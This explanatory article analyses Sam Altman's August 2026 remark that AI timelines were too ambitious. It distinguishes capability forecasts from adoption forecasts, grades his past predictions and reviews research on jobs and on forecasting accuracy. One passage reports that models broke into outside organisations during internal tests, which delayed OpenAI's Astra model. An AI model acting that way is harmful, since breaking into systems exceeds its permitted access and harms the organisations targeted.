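# Sam Altman's August 2026 statement that AI timelines were too ambitious

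## What did Sam Altman say, and in answer to what?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August 2026, Altman said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" while discussing how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would upend existing businesses. He meant that people and companies were taking longer than he had expected to change what they do. Some headlines presented the remark as a broad admission that he had been wrong about AI, but he did not say that AI itself was improving more slowly than he had expected.

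Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. From 2014 to 2019 he was also president of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches young companies, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a language model, a system that learns to write from very large amounts of text, and it was clearly stronger than the model behind the first ChatGPT. Altman says his mistaken expectation began when GPT-4 arrived. Senra's weekly show began in 2025 with Daniel Ek of Spotify as its first guest, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

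### Two kinds of timeline

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do something, such as write and test a large program without help. An adoption timeline is a forecast of when people and firms will use that ability widely enough to change how they work or what they buy. The two dates can be years apart. Suppose an AI system can build a good replacement for an accounting package next month, but most accountants are still renewing their old software licences five years later. A forecast of "next month" would be right about capability but years too early for adoption.

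When people who work on AI say "timelines" without qualification, they usually mean when AI will reach some level of capability. Most often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as able as people across most intellectual work. A listener used to that meaning could easily think Altman was saying AGI would arrive later than expected.

Adoption in this sense also requires more than use. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question each morning and then spends the day in the same spreadsheet program as before is a user, but the company that sells the program has lost no business. The AI Corner, a newsletter, puts OpenAI's audience at 900 million people a week. In December 2025, Altman told the television host Jimmy Fallon that the rise of ChatGPT might be moving too quickly for comfort, Fore (2025) reported in Fortune. That is consistent with what he told Senra eight months later.

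### The question about Shopify

Talk of another chief executive, Tobi Lütke, led the conversation to timelines. He co-founded Shopify, whose software runs online shops for more than four million merchants, and has led it since 2008, according to the episode notes in Metacast's *Tobi Lütke, Shopify* (2026). He had been Senra's guest on 18 January 2026, in an episode with a late chapter on "AI Revolution: 2026 and Beyond".

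The fullest account of the order of questions is an edited Chinese translation, *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), from 新浪网 (Sina). In it, Senra begins by asking why Altman finds Lütke so interesting. Altman answers that Lütke writes software and tries the models himself, sends OpenAI unusually precise feedback, and is six to eight months ahead of other chief executives. Senra then brings up Lütke's prediction that 2026 would be the year in which every business is up for grabs, meaning that a newcomer building with AI from the start could take its customers. Lütke had said that somebody was going to build the AI-native version of Shopify and that he intended to be that person, so at night he rebuilt the product from scratch to see what it would look like.

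Altman agreed with only part of this. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes him as not sure that 2026 would be "the year that every business feels up for grabs" and as saying he "might disagree with him a little bit there". 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, says he explicitly rebutted Lütke, which is too strong for "a little bit". In Sina's version, he says only that he would be somewhat more conservative about timing and that he understands the feeling.

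Senra asked whether every industry would be contested in the long run. Altman said not literally every one would be. Some businesses that have almost nothing to do with AI might become more valuable, he said, because people would want authentic, non-technological experiences and would care more about things like sports teams. But he thought many software businesses were open to challenge. Senra asked why, and Altman's reply contained the sentence about timelines.

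### The passage itself

Altman began by saying that when GPT-4 arrived, he had expected much more disruption very soon afterwards, "with the software business up for grabs right away", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. That had not happened. He said he had been wrong about a few things, including the economy, which "just has so much inertia". By inertia he meant that people keep buying from the same company and want to keep using their tools in the same way.

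He then said he was grateful for this inertia, which would make the coming transition "smoother and slower". He continued, "But I think it means we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* has the fullest English quotation of this part of the answer, with a short omission in the middle, but it ends at that sentence. In the Chinese translation, Altman goes on to call AI one of the most incredible technologies people have ever invented and says that society and the economy will adapt to it more slowly.

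Altman's reasoning shows that he meant timelines for AI's effect on businesses, not for its capabilities. The "it" in "it means" refers to inertia, by which he meant customers' tendency to keep their habits. A firm's decision to keep buying from its old supplier is no evidence of how good the next model will be. The question he was answering was also about what would happen to businesses.

It is less clear whom Altman meant by "we". The Next Web took it to mean the industry, and Gizmodo took it to mean Altman and his fellow believers in AI. It certainly includes Lütke, whose prediction was under discussion, and Altman, who had just admitted to a wrong guess of his own.

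That guess is weaker evidence for inertia than he made it sound. To expect quick disruption in 2023, Altman had to assume both that GPT-4, or something soon after it, could do much of what software firms sell and that their customers would switch. If the customers stayed because GPT-4 was not good enough to replace what they had, the first assumption was wrong, and habit had little to do with it. Altman attributed his mistaken guess to the customers. Jez Corden, who wrote the Windows Central article, suspects the product was the reason. In Corden's view, most people do not find these tools very useful, and what Altman calls inertia may be a reasonable choice. Nothing Altman said in the passage rules that out. His remark is about adoption, but his explanation of why adoption was slow needs its own evidence.

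### What else he claimed

The rest of the interview ranged over OpenAI's history, its products, safety and the public standing of AI. Five of its claims bear on the timeline remark:

- Changing how people behave is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". His examples were the customers who kept going to Blockbuster's video shops after Netflix began posting out DVDs, and himself, since he still works through his email by hand although he has Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work.
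- AI has not yet had its "iPhone moment". The technological pieces exist, he said, as most of them did for smartphones before Apple's, and he called the missing step "mostly a product failure".
- The people building AI have explained it badly. They have talked about a 25% chance of destroying the world and about half of all jobs disappearing, and have said too little about the benefits or about how to limit the harm.
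- People should stay in control of the future. Altman fears AI that escapes human control, and he also fears power gathering in one company, model or person, a prospect he mocked in a speech addressed to "dear peasants".
- A boom in small businesses is coming, the greatest ever. The field, OpenAI included, has not talked about it enough or built enough products to speed it up.

The last of these seems slightly inconsistent with the timeline remark, because Altman said "we are about to see" the boom. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) removed the inconsistency by reporting that he expected the boom itself to arrive later than he once believed, but the words it quotes from him do not include that. The two claims would be consistent if he thinks that new firms will adopt AI quickly and established ones slowly. He may think this, but he does not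 say so in the published quotations.

### What he left out

Altman gave no new dates. The Next Web pointed out that he did not say how far off anything now is, or which of OpenAI's own forecasts he considers wrong. The only error he described was a personal expectation about software firms in 2023. Gizmodo and Windows Central both quote his phrase "few things", but inertia is the only one either goes on to report. Anyone revising a forecast because of the interview would therefore know to move it later, but not by how much.

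He also did not say that progress in the models had slowed, and several of his remarks suggest the opposite. He told Senra that the smartest people in the world are now about as smart as the smartest models, and that this is about to flip. In the Chinese translation, he declines to call the latest models smart enough, because OpenAI should always want them smarter, and says he is currently limited by how little the AI knows about him and his work. According to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he had said a month earlier on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. These remarks show that Altman had not lengthened his own capability timeline, though they don't prove that capability was on schedule.

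He did mention one delay, to a model called Astra. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI slowed its development because several companies' models, including two of OpenAI's, had broken into outside organisations during internal tests, and OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity testing first. Holding a model back because it is too good at hacking does not suggest a lack of progress.

Altman had also complained about adoption before. Early in 2026 he told an industry conference that he saw more resistance than he expected to "the diffusion, the absorption" of AI into the culture and the economy. Fortune (2026) repeated those words from The New York Times and introduced them as disappointment with the speed of AI's "advancement". Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its users, and a technology can advance quickly while it spreads slowly. So the confusion that followed the August interview had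 already appeared in March.

### How the headlines changed the claim

Gizmodo's headline ends "Before AI Goes Mainstream", but Altman does not discuss whether AI is mainstream in the passage Gizmodo quotes, and he gave no length of time. The article's comparison, that AI will take longer than expected to become as mainstream as Google's search engine or the iPhone, is Gizmodo's own. It is rightly about adoption, but "mainstream" is the wrong word for what is missing, since OpenAI has 900 million weekly users. A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that few people use AI.

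Windows Central's headline describes Altman as "wrong" about AI, without qualification, and as lamenting that he made the technology seem "scary". He had said he was wrong about the speed of disruption, and he attributed the frightening talk to "a lot of the people building AI". He came closest to including himself when he said that "we", as a field, had explained the benefits poorly. The article itself quotes both passages at length. Sina's headline, which says that AI will not change the world so fast, and SiliconANGLE's subheading, "Impact will be huge, but slower to arrive", are closer to what he meant.

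SiliconANGLE also paraphrases Altman as saying that businesses must rework their software, data access, compliance procedures and budgets before they can use what a new model offers. This is a sensible explanation of why firms move slowly, but it is different from habit, since a company waiting for its lawyers to approve a tool is not delaying out of attachment to the old one. In the direct quotations in English-language reports, Altman mentions only habit, saying that people keep buying from the same company and using their tools in the same way.

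### How firm is the wording?

The wording of the timeline sentence is reliable. Gizmodo and The Next Web print it identically, and small differences in the surrounding sentences ("they're buying" versus "they keep buying") suggest that they transcribed the recording separately. The Chinese versions agree in substance, although one calls the timelines too aggressive and the other calls them too optimistic. Both are edited translations, so they show the order and sense of the conversation but can't be used to recover Altman's exact words.

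The wording of his line about control is less certain. The Next Web has "we want people deeply in control of the future", while SiliconANGLE and TechRadar have "for people to deeply control the future". TechRadar also quotes what looks like the companion sentence in two ways in the same article, with society and the models said to "co-evolve" in one paragraph and "will evolve together" in another. Unless Altman made the point twice, at least one of those is a paraphrase inside quotation marks. *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese report of a Business Insider article, gives the same pair of sentences as SiliconANGLE in the same order, so the tidier wording may have passed from one outlet to the next. Both versions of the control line mean the same thing, but The Next Web's is safer to quote because it includes the conversational "the right approach is to say" and sounds more like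 speech.

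## What had Altman predicted before, and what came of it?

Altman's forecasts of what AI would be able to do have come true wherever the date has passed. His wrong forecasts have been about adoption and jobs. He said much the same himself three months before he spoke to Senra. On 26 May 2026, he told Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its effects on society and the economy. The quotes come from *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), an account published by the bank, which hosted the conversation.

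Altman's record only weakly supports the verdict. The capability forecasts that have come due were fairly easy to get right, and the hard ones are not yet due.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

Most of the forecasts come from essays on Altman's blog. The earliest, *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), appeared twenty months before ChatGPT. *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) gave a rough date for superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Morris (2024) covered it in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. *Reflections* (January 2025) was about agents, AI systems that use software to carry out tasks with many steps. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025) quotes that essay and Altman's interview with Bloomberg. PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be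 capable of accomplishing* reports on *Three Observations* (February 2025). Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* that June.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the company's two research goals in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The table also includes two expectations that Altman described only after they had failed.

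| Made | Forecast | Type | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | Capability | March 2026 | Came true; chatbots do both |
| March 2021 | Programs will do assembly-line work and "maybe even become companions" | Capability | March 2031 | Not due |
| 2023, disclosed August 2026 | Software business "up for grabs right away" after GPT-4 | Adoption | Soon after March 2023 | Missed, by his own account |
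| September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Capability | About 2030 to 2038 | Not due |
| January 2025 | AGI "probably" during the coming presidential term | Capability | January 2029 | Not due; no agreed definition |
| January 2025 | Agents may "materially change the output of companies" | Adoption | End of 2025 | Missed for companies in general |
| February 2025 | Everyone able to achieve more than today's most impactful person | Capability and adoption | 2035 | Not due |
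| June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" likely | Capability | End of 2026 | Came true in mathematics, where AI systems proved long-open conjectures |
| June 2025 | Robots that do "tasks in the real world" may arrive | Capability | End of 2027 | Not due; too vague to score |
| June 2025 | "Whole classes of jobs going away" | Jobs | None given | Too vague to score |
| October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | Capability | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's measurements |
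| October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | Capability | March 2028 | Not due; OpenAI has kept the date |
| Disclosed May 2026 | More entry-level office jobs gone "by now" | Jobs | May 2026 | Missed, by his own account |

The range for superintelligence depends on what "a few" thousand days means. Counting from September 2024, two thousand days ends in March 2030, three thousand at the end of 2032, and five thousand in the middle of 2038.

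Of the six forecasts in the table that have come due, the three about capability came true and the three about adoption or jobs missed. Six cases are very few, and the way they were selected favours this split. Two of the misses are private expectations that Altman chose to disclose, and he may also have had private expectations about capability that failed and that he has not disclosed.

### Goals that OpenAI marked itself

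Among Altman's capability forecasts that have reached their target dates, the research intern is the most specific. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

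OpenAI's published figures make this believable. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the available computing power had also grown a lot. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once. Interns normally need supervision too, but it's less clear how well the agents did on tasks of several days, which the definition includes and this figure does not cover. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring, so outsiders have to take its word for part of the result.

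The same problem is likely to return in March 2028. The Decoder described the goal for that date as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects, while OpenAI's September text describes an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". A system could meet the second description without meeting the first. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and said OpenAI would aim for the automated researcher and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. That answer also leaves no standard for judging his January 2025 forecast of AGI by early 2029.

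### Forecasts too vague to score

In *Thanks For the Memos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, called the sentences about 2026 and 2027 a bold prediction, but he objected to the "may" and to the vagueness of "tasks in the real world" and the new insights. He was right to object, because robot vacuum cleaners and the arms that weld car doors do tasks in the real world, so on the loosest reading the 2027 forecast was true before Altman wrote it. The forecast is demanding if it means a robot that can tidy a stranger's kitchen. Altman's essay also imagines humanoid robots that dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories, but it gives no date for them.

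Altman's wording also makes his predictions hard to check. He used "may" for agents in 2025 and robots in 2027, and only "likely" for insights in 2026. A prediction that robots may arrive in 2027 is not wrong if they do not. If he had given probabilities, readers could at least check whether the things he thought 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

This criticism matters less for the new-insights forecast than for the others. A trivial discovery would have counted under its wording, but AI systems later proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which satisfies even a strict reading.

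### Agents in 2025

Of Altman's published forecasts, the one about agents is the clearest miss. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that in 2025 ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year after Altman's essay, *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* by the computer scientist Cal Newport took the failure as its starting point.

OpenAI's own figures support Newport. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using coding agents "only in modest amounts". The agents' total running time stayed below the researchers' total working time until June. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. If agents had not yet changed the typical researcher's day at the company that makes them, they are unlikely to have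 materially changed the output of companies in general.

Inertia is a poor explanation for this delay, because OpenAI's researchers had early access to the agents, an employer that wanted the agents to succeed, and no old supplier to leave. The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks, both short and long, generally rose between January and July 2026, which suggests the agents of 2025 were not yet good enough. If so, part of this miss on adoption was a miss on capability, and Altman's good and bad forecasts are less cleanly divided than they appear in the table.

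In June 2025 Altman also changed the claim, writing that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". He was now describing what agents can do and no longer mentioned the output of companies. The June claim was right, but the January one about company output was wrong.

*The Gentle Singularity* also contains the published claim that is hardest to reconcile with his August remark. Altman wrote that people would "assimilate new tools quickly" and that society "adapts quickly", but fourteen months later he blamed the economy's inertia. His example of quick adjustment was the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, which took generations, so even this claim left room for a slow transition.

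Adoption has been slow in some areas, but in Sydney Altman described the adoption of AI coding tools as one of the fastest he had seen for any new technology in large companies. His forecast for 2025 might have been correct if he had limited it to programmers and given it another year.

### The reversal on jobs

Altman had been warning about AI's effect on work since before ChatGPT, but he gave no dates. In the opening of his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he predicted that software would do "more and more of the work that people now do" and that most people would end up worse off unless governments adapted. In June 2025 he wrote of "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", and added that the world would be getting richer so quickly that it could consider new policies. Neither passage names an occupation or a number of jobs. Dario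 Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, did give a figure that year, warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

Speaking by video link at the Sydney event, Altman took back an expectation more specific than anything in those essays. He said he had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to have gone by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) noted that he cited no employment figures. It also listed the bank that hosted him, along with HSBC, Amazon and Standard Chartered, among companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time.

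He gave his own experience as the reason. He had let an AI answer his Slack and email messages, with the note "this is Sam's AI", and then went back to answering some himself. He concluded that "we really do care about our interactions with people" and that AI would not replace the human contact in many jobs.

Altman's trial with his inbox is a weak basis for a view about employment. A chief executive's messages matter partly because of who sends them, which gives him much more protection from automation than a junior analyst who spends the day reconciling spreadsheets. The trial may have persuaded him to give this point more weight, but he had already made it in June 2025, when he wrote that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and "don't care very much about machines". The same essay predicted the loss of whole classes of jobs.

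He has also explained the same behaviour in two ways. In May, he said that answering his own messages showed how much people value human contact. In August, he told Senra that working through his email by hand was an example of inertia. If people want to deal with a human, many jobs are safe for a long time, however good AI becomes, but if they are only slow to change their habits, the job losses he feared may still come later.

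Altman left that second possibility open. At the same event, he called economic adoption "still very early", which would be enough to explain why few jobs had gone, and he said of the risk to jobs that "it still may" prove real. Reuters opened its report by saying he had ruled out a global jobs apocalypse, but his own words were a little softer: "I don't think we're going to have the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about. He asked for more time on whether AI was producing measurable productivity gains, and said he would be more concerned if people were still asking a year later, in May 2027.

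### What employment studies have measured

Studies of the whole American workforce support Altman's view that AI has not caused mass unemployment. The best-known series comes from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a companion to the lab's October 2025 report, shows that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed remarkably steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A job is highly exposed if AI could help with a large part of its tasks.

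The lab also asked whether the mix of occupations was changing faster than it did when computers and the internet spread. As Friedman explains in *AI and Jobs*, it used a dissimilarity index built from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. The usual form of such an index is

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i(t)-s_i(0)|$$

where $s_i$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$ at the start and at time $t$. If programmers fall from 3% of workers to 2% while nurses rise from 3% to 4%, and nothing else moves, $D$ is one percentage point: one worker in a hundred would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. An update of 14 October 2026 again showed no link between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

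Friedman objects that this method does not measure changes within a job. An accountant who used to prepare reports and now checks an AI's drafts is still counted as an accountant. The index also does not account for age, so it might not change at all if a firm stops hiring junior accountants and keeps its senior ones for longer.

A survey of workers points the same way as the Yale data. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3%, or fewer than forty people, said yes, and about 9% said they had won a promotion or other advancement related to AI. The survey has a similar limitation to the Yale data, because a question about lost jobs misses people who never got a first job.

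The evidence of harm is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. Its August 2026 revision, with data through June 2026, reports no economy-wide displacement. However, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers was about 15% on the same measure in July 2025, 虎嗅网 reported.

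The 19% is the gap between employment in the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs to AI. If both groups started at 100 and employment in the less exposed occupations grew to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed occupations at about 89, so part of the gap would come from growth in the less exposed ones. Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people and made few dismissals. The pattern persists when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates. It shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The three economists call their results early descriptive indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

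Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same trouble in the government's household survey. They compared unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers for people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. To account for the general state of the economy, they then compared the change with that for older graduates and for young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting those who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. A modest rise could be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

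These two results are compatible. The Stanford economists count employment in exposed occupations, which falls when a graduate who can't find work as a programmer takes a job in a café. Fairlie and Wu's measure does not change, because the graduate is still employed. Their measure also leaves out anyone who went back to university because the job market looked bad.

French data show that hiring can weaken without a visible loss of jobs overall. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in October 2026 that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was similar to that at other firms. Anthropic has also reported tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower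 Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measure exposure by what people do with Claude, the company's own AI. That is better than guessing from lists of tasks, but it misses work that people do with other companies' models.

There is less agreement about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford economists report an effect on employment but not on base pay. Apollo may have found no employment effect because an average over workers of all ages could easily hide a fall among the youngest. Its wage result is harder to attribute to AI. The decline was largest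 among service workers, and top earners showed no significant change, although AI has so far been used mainly in highly skilled desk work.

The Burning Glass Institute produced the largest recent estimate of missing jobs together with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than expected from growth between 2005 and 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI is very unlikely to have started this decline, which began only one month after GPT-4 was released. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

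Altman said he was wrong about entry-level office jobs, the part of the workforce where the evidence that AI has had an effect is strongest. He said the effect was smaller than he had expected, but he never published a number, so nobody can check how much smaller. The gap for young workers was still widening in June 2026, so his old forecast may turn out to have been early.

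## Were other forecasters too ambitious as well?

Altman's "we've all been too ambitious" fits AI company leaders and only a handful of other people. Since early 2025, most people who made numerical forecasts about AI have underestimated its abilities, its revenue, and even how much work people would do with it. They were roughly right that it would not yet have a large effect on the economy.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what they said would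 happen in six months happened in six to 18.

His clearest example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

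Todd gives two reasons for his own low guesses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it might fall back to the older, slower trend. He also predicted gains in percentage points. When a model is bad at a test, its score tends to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds the same few points every year will be far too low within two years.

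Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a verdict of "underestimated" supports his own argument from March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the surveys behind his scores mostly support that verdict too. A bigger limitation is that the period he covers starts two years after GPT-4. The mistake Altman admitted was about 2023, so these forecasts can't show whether other people made the same mistake then.

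### The surveys behind the scores

Several of Todd's comparisons come from a panel he joined, known as LEAP. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science. The experts included 97 research staff at policy think tanks and 60 economists, so "expert" here often means someone who studies AI's effects rather than someone who builds it.

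LEAP's coding forecast soon proved too cautious. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three of them and GPT-5.2 solved five, so AI had improved less than the rise in the record score suggested. That is a fair point about the size of the error, but AI still reached the score forecast for 2030 years early.

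The panel's next forecast missed just as quickly. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, with a starting figure of an hour and a half, and all three groups expected three to three and a half hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

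Forecasters made similar errors in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of their near-term forecasts. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

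People who build AI systems were no better at the longest-range forecasts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of a survey, begun in 2016, of people who have published at the main AI conferences. By Todd's account, their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

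*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the survey's 2023 round. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's respondents had said. But they gave 2116 as the even-odds date for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap, because the question was about when machines could do the jobs, and a machine that beats people at every task can do every job. The gap mostly shows how much such answers depend on wording, which is a reason to trust the short-range numerical forecasts more.

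### Errors by kind of question

Todd's and LEAP's figures fall into four kinds of forecast. The table also includes AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

| Kind | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Capability | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% | Too low |
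| Capability | Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (all groups) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Too low |
| Capability | AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 | 28 years late |
| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Revenue | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion | Too low |
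| Adoption | Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Too low |
| Economy | Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | None | About right |

The adoption row is awkward for Altman's claim that everyone was too ambitious about adoption. But it is one small miss, and Todd notes that the outcome was within his own range. The row also measures use, not changes in what firms buy, and 5.7% of a forty-hour week is only a little over two hours. None of these surveys covered how soon newcomers would take customers from established software companies, a shift Altman had expected after GPT-4.

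According to Aigazine's summary, LEAP's experts forecast that AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 4.1% when they answered. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, so it would have to roughly triple in five years to match their forecast.

Revenue is a better measure than use of whether customers are spending differently, and it has also beaten the forecasts. But it can rise quickly when a few firms spend heavily, so it isn't conclusive either. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* reviews 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected AI revenue at a run rate of about $100 billion. In spring 2026, the scorecard rated revenue as well short of that figure, with the highest estimate at about $60 billion. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion.

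### Who was too ambitious?

Company leaders were too ambitious by Todd's scoring, and their record looks worse in a list of their best-known predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs high-profile public predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were by heads of AI companies. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code that year, and the third miss was Altman's forecast about agents. High-profile predictions tend to be rasher than most, so the site's 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general.

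Their staff share some of the optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of Anthropic staff with those of American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers think so about theirs. It's too early to check these forecasts, and after the past 18 months it would be rash to assume that the staff are wrong. But the gap suggests that the people Altman means by "we" may expect much more from AI than the public does.

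The fourth missed forecast on the website's list came from Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist and pioneer of neural networks, who predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Among forecasts from outside the companies' leadership, it is the closest parallel to Altman's mistake about software firms.

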